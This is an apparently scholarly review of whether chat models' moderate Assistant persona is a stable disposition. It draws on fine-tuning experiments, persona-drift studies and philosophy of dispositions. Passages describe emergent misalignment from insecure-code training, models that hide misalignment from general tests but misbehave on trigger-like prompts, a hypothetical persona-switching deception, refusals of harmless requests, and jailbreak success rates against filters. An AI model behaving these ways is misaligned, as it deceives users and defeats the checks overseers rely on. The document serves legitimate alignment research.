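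Only some of the training therefore produces a model that both acts harmfully and describes itself as harmful. The other models might have adopted the persona of a hypocrite, who does harm while claiming to be good, or they might have learned harmful habits without changing how they describe themselves. A preliminary analysis supports the second explanation, since the directions for harmful behaviour and for self-assessment were nearly perpendicular in every model. In either case, asking a fine-tuned model whether it is safe is an unreliable test.

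Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, propose that harmful fine-tuning also damages a model's ability to represent characters in general. They assigned 100 ordinary personas, such as a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan plants, to versions of GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and two Qwen models. Each persona answered 30 questions from a standard questionnaire on moral values, with ratings from 0 to 5, and repeated each answer ten times. For GPT-4o, they also used a personality questionnaire. The share of ratings at either end of the scale changed as follows:

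| Version of GPT-4o | Moral questionnaire | Personality questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 19% | 30% |
| After secure code | 48% | 27% |
| After insecure code | 73% | 60% |

Training on insecure code therefore made a range of characters more extreme, most of them unrelated to coding or villainy. Even the harmless training more than doubled the share of extreme moral ratings, though it did not do the same on the personality questionnaire. A model can apparently become much less moderate in its moral ratings without becoming hostile.

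The personas also became less consistent. After training on insecure code, GPT-4o's ratings differed by at least four points between repetitions for 109 of the 3,000 persona-question pairs, compared with two after training on secure code and none before training. General confusion probably doesn't explain this, because all three versions made no mistakes on a simple task with similar response instructions. In one of the Qwen models, Qwen3 235B, activations for 1,000 personas varied along fewer directions after harmful training, though the difference was small outside the final layers.

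These results suggest that training on insecure code doesn't simply replace the Assistant with a villain. When Costa and Vicente told the original models to play toxic characters, the models gave low importance to care and fairness. The models trained on insecure code had become misaligned and more extreme, but they still rated both values highly when they answered without a persona.

### Training on a political or moral stance

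The datasets in these experiments contain mostly insecure code, bad advice or factual errors. An extreme political or moral stance is different, because a person can hold one without lying or trying to harm anybody. None of these experiments trained a model on such a stance alone, so their misalignment rates don't show how much that training would change the rest of the persona.

The closest evidence comes from Woodruff, who reported in 2025 that fine-tuning on unpopular aesthetic preferences, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, could cause emergent misalignment. Li and colleagues found that, in Qwen2.5 32B, the misalignment direction from this training was close to the one from training on bad medical advice, with an average cosine similarity of 0.80. Training on an opinion can therefore change a model much more broadly, even if the opinion is harmless and can't be factually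 wrong. But the preferences in that dataset were odd enough to suggest someone perverse or sarcastic, and most political opinions aren't.

Some of the features that Vetter and colleagues tested have moral or political content. Strengthening one for strict views on gender roles made 35% of Gemma 2 9B's answers misaligned, and strengthening one for propagandistic praise did the same for 25% of Llama 3.1 8B's. This suggests that a strong stance and a hostile character can share a representation. However, they selected features that had become more active during harmful training, so these aren't typical of features for moral views. One of the eight test questions is also about gender roles, so the first feature could directly produce a bad answer to it.

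If a model learns from fine-tuning by inferring what kind of person would write the training text, training it on one opinion should also give it other traits typical of people who hold that opinion. Training on arguments for lower taxes would make it more conservative on other issues, without producing a persona that wants to enslave humanity. Training on a view held mostly by violent extremists would be more likely to produce a hostile persona. The persona experiments with system prompts make the spread to other opinions plausible, since models inferred whole sets of opinions from short labels. To test these predictions, researchers would need to fine-tune models on one issue at a time and measure their opinions on other issues separately from their hostility.

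### How easily further training restores the Assistant

Wang and colleagues found that a little good data could reverse most of the effect. They took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code and trained it further on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Training it instead on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, lowered the rate to 0.5% in the same number of steps.

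The 6,000 examples were the size of the dataset, not the smallest number that would have displaced the Assistant, so this result doesn't show that the Assistant is much easier to restore than to displace, as a robust disposition would be. The recovery was also incomplete, because on a broader set of tests some kinds of misbehaviour hadn't returned to their original level after 180 steps. The model trained on health advice also continued to write more insecure code than the one trained on secure code, so the good advice may have suppressed the hostile persona without undoing what the model had learned.

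In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) compared training towards misalignment with training away from it in the same model. They took 6,000 personal finance questions with risky answers from Turner and colleagues' dataset and had GPT-4o write a safe answer to each question. They then trained Qwen2.5 14B on the safe and unsafe answers in alternating phases. At first, the results seemed to show a strong pull towards the Assistant, because about 40 safe examples removed most of the misalignment and another round of training on unsafe answers didn't bring it back.

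The researchers then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the unsafe ones. When they shortened the safe answers to a similar length, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and unsafe advice could misalign the model again. The experiment covered one model and one main subject, and it doesn't show that a difference in length also explains OpenAI's result. But a fair comparison between displacing and restoring the Assistant needs good and bad examples that match in length and style as well as in number.

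## What holds the default in place and what restores it

The Assistant persona sometimes returns without being asked for, and some of its values persist across a wide range of roles. These findings are the best evidence that a model's moderation is more than a default mode.

### Values that hardly change between roles

In *Inertia in Moral and Value Judgments of Large Language Models*, Lee, Lee and Cho (2024) gave seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, 200 personas built at random from details such as age, religion, occupation and country. In each persona, the model answered two standard questionnaires on morals and values, on a scale from 1 ("not at all like me") to 6 ("very much like me"). On average, about 60% of the answers fell on a single option, regardless of persona.

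The researchers measured this clustering with an inertia index:

I(d) = 1 − H(p_d) / log₂ 6

Here p_d is the distribution of answers on moral concern d across the personas, and H is its entropy, which measures in bits how spread out the answers are. The index is 0 if the model uses all six options equally and 1 if it always picks the same one. A second measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, compares the distributions of answers with and without a persona, and is 0 when they are identical.

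| Moral concern | Inertia index | Divergence from answers without a persona | Share of answers on two options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 0.499 | 0.288 | 91% |
| Harm | 0.460 | 0.285 | 89% |
| Loyalty to one's group | 0.201 | 0.470 | 68% |
| Authority | 0.186 | 0.476 | 66% |
| Purity | 0.166 | 0.432 | 62% |

A model would score 0.499 if it spread its answers evenly over about two and a half options, and 0.166 if it spread them over about four and a half. In all seven models, concerns about harm and fairness were more stable than the other three concerns.

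The personas did change some values a great deal. In three models the researchers examined more closely, the importance of tradition averaged 2.48 for non-religious personas and 4.32 for Orthodox ones. Religion had less than a quarter as much effect on universalism, the concern for everyone's welfare.

Lee and colleagues see the stable values as a built-in orientation that persona prompts can't override, but their personas were ordinary people, and most ordinary people, whatever their religion or job, think it wrong to hurt a defenceless animal. A model that imitated them perfectly would also show high inertia on harm. A better test is a character who doesn't care about harm. The inertia disappeared when Costa and Vicente told models to play toxic characters, and the models rated both care and fairness as unimportant. The order of the questions also mattered, as the corrected score for harm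 fell from 0.60 to 0.14 when the researchers shuffled it.

Models also give fairly consistent answers when researchers rephrase a question. For *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) wrote 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics and compared each model's answers across paraphrases, related questions, four languages, and multiple-choice and open-ended formats. The large models were at least as consistent as the 165 people who answered some of the same questions. The paper's inconsistency score ranges from 0, for perfect consistency, to a worst possible average of about 0.46. On related questions about a single American topic, people scored 0.29, the chat version of Llama 3 70B scored 0.19, and its base version scored 0.12.

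The base model was the most consistent, even though it should have the widest range of personas. The way consistency was measured may explain this. The measure compares the probabilities that a model gives to each option, so a base model that always split its probability evenly between support and opposition would count as perfectly consistent without holding any position. The human participants could give only one answer at a time, so every change of mind counted in full.

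The Llama 3 chat model's consistency depended on the subject. Its inconsistency score was about 0.4 on euthanasia, close to the worst possible, and 0 on women's rights. Post-training seems to have given it firm positions on some topics but not others, much as Timoneda found with Nazism and pineapple on pizza.

Other changes of context have larger effects. In *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives* (2023), irrelevant material shifted the values an early version of ChatGPT expressed. For example, its answers on the value of stimulation changed when the preceding text was about gospel music instead of jazz.

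*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, compares the values models express when they advise someone on a decision with those they express when they make the decision themselves. This change of role affected the expressed values more than language, theme or sampling temperature did. GigaChat 2 Max shifted by 0.461 on the benchmark's scale and DeepSeek v3.2 by only 0.071, although DeepSeek was much less stable on one of the benchmark's two axes than on the other. Three of the models tested were stable on both axes and three were sensitive on both. A model that gives moderate advice therefore won't necessarily act on the same values.

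### Roles that fade during a conversation

An assigned role often weakens over a conversation. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other under different system prompts, such as one to reply in French and another to be joyful. In each round, the researchers replaced the latest message with a test question and used a short program to check whether the reply still followed the system prompt. Llama 2 70B followed its instructions markedly less well within eight rounds, and GPT-3.5 had the same problem.

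The researchers suspected the attention mechanism, which determines how much each earlier token influences the next one. They added up the attention that went to the system prompt:

π(t) = Σ_i α_{t,i}

Here α_{t,i} is the weight on token i of the system prompt when the model produces token t. In a smaller Llama model, the total weight on the system prompt stayed nearly constant within each reply but fell sharply from one turn to the next. Amplifying attention to the system prompt made the model follow the instructions for longer, which supports the explanation without proving it.

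If this is why roles fade, the Assistant may return because the instruction for the other role has lost its influence, not because anything pulls the model back. As Llama 2 stopped following its own instructions, it began to follow its partner's, which fits this reading because a strong pull towards the Assistant should have prevented it. The same decay can weaken a system prompt that a developer wrote to keep a model safe.

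*Persistent Personas?* found the return towards baseline in newer models, such as Gemma 3 27B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, over dialogues of more than 100 rounds. The personas were fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat and the computer HAL 9000. Some dialogues were interviews with the character, and others consisted of ordinary requests for recipes or travel plans. At ten points, the researchers added test questions to the conversation so far. The measured personality traits moved away from those that fit the character and towards those of the model with no persona. The models also refused more unsafe requests as the dialogues went on, approaching the refusal rate of the default Assistant. All the dialogues fit within the model's context window, so the character description was available throughout.

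The characters faded faster in the dialogues about recipes and travel, possibly because the questions were practical, as with Lu and colleagues' insider-trading broker. They also faded in the interviews, where every question invited the model to stay in character, and answers about the character's own background got worse at about the same rate in both kinds of dialogue. These two findings are better evidence of a pull towards the default than the faster fading is, although fading attention to the system prompt could also explain them.

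In the interviews, the models also became more likely to refuse harmless requests, so a higher refusal rate late in a conversation can reflect indiscriminate caution as well as the return of the Assistant's judgement.

### Partisans who drift back in debate

Simulated partisans provide a more specific test, because researchers can compare the partisans' final views with the model's own opinion. In *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*, Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024) created 40 Republican and 40 Democratic characters and had them debate gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration. A third participant, described only as an American, represented the model's default. After each round, every participant rated how serious the problem was from 0 to 10. The researchers kept these ratings out of the conversation so that they couldn't influence it.

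In GPT-3.5, the default participant kept its position while the partisans moved towards it. When the default favoured one party's view, the partisan on the other side moved the most. When it favoured neither, both moved to the middle. The partisans therefore returned to the model's own opinion, which was only sometimes moderate. They did so even when the default participant was absent from the debate. Two simulated Republicans talking to each other also became more moderate, whereas people who talk mainly to those who agree with them tend to become more extreme.

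Taubenfeld and colleagues then changed the default itself. They had the small model Mistral 7B answer 100 political questions as a partisan, 20 times each, and fine-tuned it on the 2,000 answers. Afterwards, characters with the same descriptions drifted towards the new opinion. This is good evidence that the model's default opinion causes the drift, since only the weights had changed. The default was also easy to change, as the training took less than ten minutes on one graphics card.

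In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), the Republican participant gradually moved towards the neutral position, while the Democratic and neutral participants hardly moved. A left-leaning default would explain this, although the paper also attributes some attitude changes to the make-up of the group.

Some newer models still drift back toward neutral, but not all do. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, paired models for 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics and had each model rate its own stance after every turn. The Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to become more neutral whichever side they were assigned, and some GPT models assigned to oppose the proposition became more supportive of it. But Grok 4.1 stayed strongly supportive throughout. Without an assigned side, the models settled at different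 positions, with Grok more supportive and Claude Haiku 4.5 somewhat opposed.

Ko and Geiping also measured how much each model came to write like its partner. They turned each model's final reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculated

α = ⟨m − s_A, s_B − s_A⟩ / ‖s_B − s_A‖²

Here s_A is where model A ends up after debating a copy of itself, s_B is the same for model B, and m is where A ends up after debating B. A value of 0 means A did not move towards B, and 1 means it moved the whole distance. Claude Haiku averaged 0.27 and GPT-4.1 nano 0.67. Nearly all the models also moved in directions unrelated to their partner, by about 0.8 times the distance between s_A and s_B. The measure covers style and subject matter as well as opinion, but it shows that a long conversation can draw a model towards both its own habits and another model's.

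The drift doesn't necessarily depend on persuasion. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) compared simulated citizens with a real panel that had considered whether to resume construction of a plant. The real panel recommended resuming, but the simulated citizens ended with a majority against in all six models tested. Preventing the simulated citizens from hearing one another changed the final shares by at most nine percentage points. They were also less likely to accept an argument attributed to another participant than the same argument with no source. Their conclusion seems to have come mainly from the model's reaction to the material. But when the researchers told each simulated citizen how the corresponding real person had first answered, most took that side, and the results came closer to the panel's.

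Some models fail to play an adversarial role even before any discussion begins. In *Can AI agents make law?*, Ricaud and Galushko (2026) had six families of models draft constitutions for an imagined community of AI agents, with one model playing all the delegates in each session. Half the sessions included the Hegemon, a delegate meant to oppose the others. When the Mistral and Elephant models played the Hegemon, it voted for every provision, and even its opening proposals were indistinguishable from those of cooperative delegates. When the Z-AI model played it, it voted against 94% of provisions.

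The Mistral and Elephant results are some of the clearest recent cases of a cooperative default overriding an assigned role. But the role mostly required disagreement, so the failure to maintain it may reflect excessive agreeableness more than a commitment to moderate values. An agreeable model could be just as reluctant to contradict a user with extreme opinions.

### Elasticity

Earlier training can also resist later training. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, call this elasticity. They treat a language model as a way of compressing text, since a model that predicts a text well needs fewer bits to store it. Suppose a model has learned from a very large pre-training dataset D₁ and a much smaller alignment dataset D₂, and someone then trains it on a little new data. Under the assumptions of their theorem, the effects on the two older datasets differ roughly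 in inverse proportion to their sizes:

|change in compression of D₂| / |change in compression of D₁| ~ |D₁| / |D₂|

If D₁ is 1,000 times as large as D₂, the new data disturbs what the model learned from D₂ roughly 1,000 times as much as what it learned from D₁. Similarly, when two springs joined end to end are pulled, the weaker one stretches further.

Ji and colleagues tested the idea on open models with up to 13 billion parameters. They found it easier to return a model to an earlier stage of its training than to move it forward to a later one. Models trained more on safe or positive answers also deteriorated faster at first when the researchers trained them on the opposite kind. This rebound was stronger in larger models and in models with more pre-training.

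Elasticity makes a model's earlier behaviour persist, but that behaviour isn't necessarily the Assistant's. A model learns many characters in pre-training, and it learns the Assistant mostly from the smaller fine-tuning dataset. Further training should therefore tend to return a chat model to something like its base version, which can produce fanatics and villains as well as moderates.

The same reasoning could also help explain how the Assistant is restored after a small harmful fine-tuning. A few thousand examples of insecure code are far less data than all of post-training, so the hostile persona should be easier to dislodge than the Assistant. Ji and colleagues' theorem doesn't prove this, but the prediction would fit OpenAI's finding that a little good data removed most emergent misalignment. The theorem also simplifies how models learn, and it is less clear how it applies to reinforcement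 learning, which doesn't use a fixed set of answers.

### Training a character to last

Developers can try to make the default persona harder to displace by training its character directly. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) start with a list of first-person statements describing the character they want a model to have. A second model uses the list to write replies in character, and the researchers train the first model to prefer these to its usual replies. They then have the first model, in character, write reflections on itself and conversations with itself, and train it further on those texts.

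In small open models, the resulting characters withstood instructions to abandon them better than characters created by a system prompt or a steering vector. Sturgeon and colleagues likewise found that a historical character defended its false beliefs much more firmly after similar training. But Maiya and colleagues also trained a malevolent persona, so the method can make a character robust whether or not it is moderate. A robust Assistant would therefore be robust because of its training, not because moderate views have a natural advantage.

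Another approach changes the text that a model is first trained on. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on different amounts of writing about AI. Adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AI reduced the models' misalignment score from 45% to 9%, while adding documents about misbehaving AI raised it. Post-training made these differences smaller but didn't remove them.

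Such documents give more weight to the voice of a well-behaved AI in the mixture formula. If elasticity pulls a model back towards its pre-training data, the documents should also improve the behaviour it returns to. It remains to be tested whether the effect is as large in frontier models, which have far more pre-training and post-training.

Inoculation prompting is for developers who have to train on data with an unwanted trait. During training, they add an instruction that asks for the trait, then remove it when people use the model. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Tan and colleagues give the example of training answers written in Spanish and in all capital letters. If the training prompt tells the model to speak Spanish, the finished model uses capitals but still answers in English. The technique also reduced emergent misalignment.

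It probably works because the training answers are weak evidence of a malicious speaker when the prompt asks for the bad behaviour. That would also explain why Betley and colleagues' educational version of the insecure code had no similar effect on GPT-4o.

However, a model trained this way may learn to misbehave only in certain contexts. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Dubiński and colleagues that tested further training on harmless data, inoculation, and dilution (mixing harmful examples with many harmless ones). All three hid emergent misalignment from general tests, but the models still misbehaved when a prompt resembled the original training data.

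A general test can easily miss a hostile persona that appears only on some topics. Suppose a model gives misaligned answers to 40% of questions about code and to none of the others. If one test question in 200 is about code, the overall rate is 0.2%, and a few errors by the judge could produce the same result. After any of these treatments, a low rate of misaligned answers to general questions shows that the model usually answers as the Assistant, but it doesn't show that the hostile persona is gone. To find out, developers would have to include questions similar to the harmful training data.

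Some of a model's original behaviour can survive retraining. After Villegas-Suarez and colleagues trained a model on wrong answers, it gave wrong answers when responding in its own words, but it still assigned more probability to the correct answers in multiple-choice questions. The model became misaligned despite retaining this knowledge.

### Safeguards outside the model

A commercial chatbot often includes filters as well as a model. An input classifier checks the user's message before the model answers, and an output classifier checks the answer before or while the user sees it. Either can block a harmful exchange even if the model no longer behaves like the Assistant at all. Activation capping changes the model's own computation, but like the filters, it works only while it is switched on.

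Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, tested such filters on a 2024 version of Claude, using 10,000 synthetic prompts designed to get around its safety training. The classifiers reduced the share of attempts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%.

A user who sees a refusal usually can't tell whether the model or a filter produced it. If a model gives harmful answers to a share c of requests and the filters block a share g of those answers, the harmful share that reaches users is

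c (1 − g)

With c at 86% and g at 95%, this is 4.3%. A model that gives harmful answers to only 9% of the same requests, behind filters that catch only half of those answers, would do slightly worse, at 4.5%. The two products would look almost the same from outside, although the second model holds its default far better.

Filters for training data can also miss datasets that would change a model's character. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues ran the safety classifier Llama Guard on their datasets of false but harmless-looking facts, and it flagged at most 2.2% of any one dataset. A second language model used to detect harm flagged at most 1.2%. Both flagged at least 76% of the examples in openly harmful datasets of medical and financial advice.

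The same ambiguity affects system cards, which are developers' reports on testing new models. A refusal rate for the whole product doesn't measure how stable the model's persona is, and even the model's own refusal rate covers only harmful requests. To measure stability directly, testers would switch off the filters and record how far the model's opinions and manner shift under an assigned role or over a long conversation, and whether they return to the default afterwards.

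According to Ko and Geiping, Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 describes conversations between copies of the model that began with philosophy, moved on to mutual gratitude and ended in exchanges of symbols. This happened in more than 90% of the conversations. Claude Opus 4 is no longer current and the conversations ended peacefully, but the model had left its usual manner without an attack, an assigned character or a human user.

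## What it would mean for moderation to be a disposition

A disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way under certain conditions. A glass is fragile because it tends to break when struck, and it is fragile even if nobody ever strikes it. If a chat model's moderation is a disposition, it is a tendency to answer contested questions calmly and to hedge or stay near the middle.

The simplest definition of a disposition is that a thing would give a certain response whenever a certain condition occurred, but this definition has well-known counterexamples, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Dispositions* (2006). Under it, models would have no disposition to moderation, since they hardly ever chose the neutral label after reading the revolutionary's paragraph.

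A fragile glass wrapped in packing material wouldn't break if struck. Most people would still call it fragile, because the packing only blocks the process by which the blow would break it. Philosophers call this masking. In 1994, C. B. Martin described a different case, in which a device senses when a conductor is about to touch a live wire and makes the wire dead before they touch. The wire loses its disposition to conduct just when contact would have revealed it. Philosophers call such dispositions finkish.

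A thing can also respond as if it had a disposition that it lacks. A styrofoam dish isn't fragile, but it would break when struck if a man who hated the sound heard it and tore the dish apart. Similarly, a chat product could look moderate because a filter blocked every extreme answer, even if the model had no tendency towards moderation.

Unlike the wire, which loses the property that makes it live, the packed glass keeps the structure that makes it fragile. To apply this distinction to a language model, we have to decide what has the disposition. Lewis, in *Finkish Dispositions*, considers a person and a disc that would look yellow to him if they came together. In simple cases it doesn't matter whether we ascribe the disposition to the person, the disc or the pair. In a finkish case it does, because the meeting might change either of them.

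A chat model's answer depends on both its weights and the text in its context. A prompt changes the context but not the weights, so it can remove moderation if moderation belongs to the weights together with the conversation so far, but can only mask it if moderation belongs to the weights alone.

### Whether each method masks or removes moderation

An instruction to adopt an extreme persona seems to mask a model's moderation the way packing material masks a glass's fragility. It comes from outside, does not change the weights, and has no effect once deleted. But the model's readiness to obey the instruction is part of its weights, so a closer comparison is a glass that produces its own padding on request.

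Philosophers disagree about such cases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sungho Choi argues that an object isn't fragile if something in its own make-up would remove its fragile structure whenever it was struck, and several others reject this. Even on Choi's view, a chat model could be moderate, since it abandons moderation only when something in the context prompts it to adopt another voice, not at every contested question. One could say that the model is disposed to be moderate when nobody has assigned it a role. Choi and Gundersen treat the packed glass similarly, as disposed to break only when struck without its packing.

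Adding such conditions can make the claim empty, because "the model is moderate unless something makes it otherwise" is true of any system that is ever moderate. To avoid this, one has to name the exceptions in advance. An assigned role is a reasonable exception, because the user has asked for a performance. Emotional conversations and users who mention their political party are harder to exempt, because they are part of ordinary use. The default weakens or shifts in both cases.

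Examples in the prompt also leave the weights unchanged. In the mixture formula, each example adds evidence for another persona without reducing the Assistant's prior probability. With enough examples, the original tendency no longer shows.

A steering vector is harder to classify. As with packing, the weights stay the same and the effect ends when the researcher stops adding the vector. But the vector changes the internal state that would have produced the moderate answer, which makes it more like the device attached to the wire. When Lu and colleagues gave Gemma the role of a judge and asked who it was, it normally described itself as an AI imitating a judge. Under steering, it often gave itself software-like or mystical names instead.

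Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, but it may only mask the original disposition rather than remove it. If so, some of the model's original evaluations should remain despite its new behaviour. Sturgeon and colleagues looked for evidence of this in what models represent as true. System prompts, examples and fine-tuning on in-character answers all changed what the models said but had little effect on those representations, so this kind of fine-tuning can resemble a mask.

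Harmful fine-tuning had a larger effect than in-character training. The researchers also tested a version of Llama 3.3 70B that had become broadly misaligned after narrow training. False claims that denied atrocities or praised their perpetrators moved 0.28 of the way from the average false statement to the average true one, compared with 0.05 for historical characters' mistakes after in-character training. The misaligned model maintained its false claims 56% of the time when challenged. It relied on them in later reasoning 82% of the time, while the model trained on in-character answers relied on its character's mistakes 34.5% of the time.

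The two sets of claims were about different subjects, so the comparison is rough, and the probes may track something other than belief. Even harmful fine-tuning doesn't completely remove the Assistant persona, since Vetter and colleagues restored most of its behaviour by strengthening one of its features.

Some fine-tuned models are finkish in a stricter sense. They seem moderate on general tests and lose their moderation only when a question resembles their training data.

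These cases make a measure of degree more useful than a yes or no. In an account that the Stanford Encyclopedia attributes to Manley and Wasserman, a thing has a disposition if it would give the response in a suitable proportion of the possible cases, and it has more of the disposition if the proportion is higher. Auditors already measure models this way, by counting answers. The main difficulty is that nobody has a principled way to decide how much each case should count. Auditors have the same problem, since a model's rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on which questions they choose. Weighting the cases by how often they occur in real use would be sensible for a product, but it would give almost no weight to rare attacks.

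### What would have the disposition

On the simulator view, a language model has no opinions of its own that an instruction could hide. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe the model as a simulator that can produce any number of characters. It maintains a range of possible characters and narrows that range as the conversation goes on, more like a performer in improvised theatre than an actor who studies a part chosen at the start.

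They illustrate this with the game of 20 questions. When a user asks a chatbot to think of an object, the chatbot can play without settling on one, as long as each answer is consistent with its earlier ones. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, it may name a different object that fits the same answers. A person who had chosen an object at the start would name the same one each time.

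Shanahan and colleagues conclude that the simulator has no beliefs, preferences or goals, and that "it is role-play all the way down". Users who get a chatbot to make threats therefore haven't exposed its real nature. By the same reasoning, its polite answers don't show that it is moderate by nature. If anything has a disposition to moderation, it is the character being simulated.

We can also apply the 20-questions test to opinions by generating a chat model's answer to a contested question many times. The answers vary much less than the object in the game. Aldahoul and colleagues tested 43 models, and most took nearly the same positions when asked again. This doesn't refute the simulator view, since a simulator could give one character most of the probability. But Shanahan and colleagues were explicitly describing base models, before any training on feedback, and this consistency suggests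 that post-training has added something.

The persona selection model gives post-training a larger role. According to Marks and colleagues, post-training refines one of the model's many characters, the Assistant, and each training example is evidence about what the Assistant is like. In one experiment they discuss, a model was trained to use archaic names for birds. Because those names were evidence about the speaker's era, the model also began to answer other questions as though it were living in the 19th century, even giving the number of American states as 38.

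According to Marks and colleagues, post-training leaves a range of possible Assistants rather than a single fixed character, and the context can make some of them more likely than others. Moderation would then be a trait that most of the likely ones share. Marks and colleagues think it reasonable to ascribe beliefs and values to the Assistant, as one does to a character in a novel, but are wary of ascribing them to the program that generates the character.

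They are unsure how much of a chat model's behaviour the Assistant explains, and describe a spectrum of possibilities. At one end, the program is like an operating system that runs the character and has no goals of its own. At the other, it is like an alien creature that has its own goals and wears the Assistant as a mask. In between, post-training might have created a simple mechanism for switching between characters.

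To show how such a switch could matter, they imagine a model that can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train the model to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to lie as Alice, or to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. If it switches, the system is deceptive although neither character lies. Similarly, a system that switched to a character who shares each user's politics could appear moderate on average, although none of its characters would be moderate.

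### Whether training reaches beneath the character

Some evidence suggests that post-training also changes what the model writes when it isn't writing as the Assistant. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user proposes two tasks, one the model usually prefers and one it strongly dislikes, and says that a coin toss will decide between them. The message stops just before the result, so the model has to continue it as the user rather than as the Assistant.

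In one version, the model gave the result that led to the preferred task 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time. The same tendency appeared across 50 versions, while the base model mostly gave each result about half the probability. In another test, the post-trained model received the opening of a text about making a biological weapon, without chat formatting, and changed the subject every time.

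Marks and colleagues offer several explanations. The model itself may have acquired the Assistant's preferences. It may have learned to write stories in which things tend to go as the Assistant would like. Or the Assistant's traits may carry over into every other character the model writes. They don't think these observations strongly support any of the views on their spectrum.

If moderation carries over to other characters in this way, it would belong partly to the model and not only to one character. That could help explain why models write unconvincing villains and why their ruthless characters make fairly mild decisions. But the coin tosses concern preferences between tasks, not opinions. A comparable test of moderation would have the base and post-trained versions of a model continue the same letter from a fanatic, outside any chat, and then compare how much each version softens him.

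Other evidence suggests that post-training leaves most of the model unchanged. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without chat formatting, it continued the text as though the request were part of a data file instead of writing the poem. Marks and colleagues also cite a study in which fewer than 1% of the features in a post-trained model were new. They expect that much more post-training could weaken their account, but they didn't notice it becoming less useful in 2025, when developers substantially expanded post-training.

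### The argument from range

A chat model could have views of its own even if it could voice any view, though people sometimes argue otherwise. A barrister who can argue either side of a case may still have an opinion about who is guilty, and a novelist who writes a convincing murderer still has opinions about murder. The claim that models can voice any view is also somewhat exaggerated, since they have trouble with villains and with unusual combinations of opinions.

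*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research on scheming by AI systems, compares models to actors. An actor whose character locks up dissidents reveals nothing fundamental about his own beliefs, and a model that behaves sinisterly in an invented scenario may reveal just as little about itself. The paper adds that models, unlike people, have no unique character behind their roles. The comparison with actors can't establish this, because if performances reveal so little about the performer, even a wide range of them can't show that the performer has no views.

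We learn an actor's opinions from what he does offstage, and dispositional theories of belief explain why. In Robert Stalnaker's version, quoted in *AI Wellbeing* (2025), to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if it were true. An actor playing a poisoner drinks from the prop bottle because he believes it contains water, whatever his character says about it. Some versions of the theory also require conscious experience, but a model could meet the others without it. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* examines internal representations as well as dispositions to act, which is a useful precaution because a model could have a fixed habit of hedging without holding any opinion.

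A model's answer when a user simply asks its opinion is better evidence about its own tendencies than its behavior after a page of instructions to be someone else. A defender of the simulator view can reply that a language model is always playing a role, because everything it writes continues some text, and even the Assistant depends on the chat format, as the poem about cats shows. But people are always in some situation too, and we don't conclude that they have no character. Plain questions aren't entirely neutral, since models' answers seem to shift toward what the asker probably wants to hear, but they don't instruct the model to play a role.

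The other useful evidence is how much it takes to change the model's answers. A chat model can assert that an invisible ether carries light as easily as it can demand the abolition of private property, so the range of claims it can voice doesn't show whether it has a firmer view about physics than about property. But its position on settled facts is much harder to shift. A one-sentence political persona changed how models represented disputed claims and left ordinary facts mostly intact, and Llama usually gave up its characters' scientific errors when someone mildly challenged them.

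The effort needed to displace the moderate persona has no common unit across methods. Nobody can say how many examples in a prompt equal one step of fine-tuning, so comparisons work best within a single method.

Whether a performance is sincere also matters less once a model can act, because a fraudulent message does the same damage whether or not the model is playing a character. Shanahan and colleagues point out that the difference between playing an agent and being one becomes "a little moot" when the model can affect the world through tools such as email.

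### How robust human moderation is

Many people would lack robust moderation if it had to survive every situation. In an experiment Stanley Milgram published in 1963, a scientist told volunteers to give another man increasingly strong electric shocks, which the volunteers didn't know were fake. Of the 40 men, 26 continued to the highest setting, although many were visibly distressed and the scientist only prompted them verbally. In a later version, two other supposed volunteers refused to go on, and only 4 of 40 participants continued to the end.

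In *Lack of Character* (2002), the philosopher John Doris argued from such experiments that small features of a situation often affect behaviour more than broad traits such as compassion do, and that most people have only narrow traits tied to particular circumstances. A person might be honest with friends but not on a tax return. If Doris is right, a model that is hard to sway about Nazism but easy to sway about pizza isn't so different from people.

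Critics have replied that this is the wrong test for character. Rachana Kamtekar argued in 2004 that character, as the ancient Greek philosophers understood it, is a way of thinking about a whole situation, not a habit of acting the same way everywhere. Psychologists have also noted that a person's behaviour averaged over many occasions is much more consistent than their individual acts. Walter Mischel and Yuichi Shoda proposed in 1995 that personality consists largely of stable patterns of response to particular situations, such as becoming aggressive when teased but not when corrected by an adult.

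Chat models seem to have patterns of this last kind. The three models that Lu and colleagues studied stayed close to the Assistant persona when helping with code and moved away from it in emotional conversations. Such a pattern is a disposition, but people usually mean more than this when they call someone moderate.

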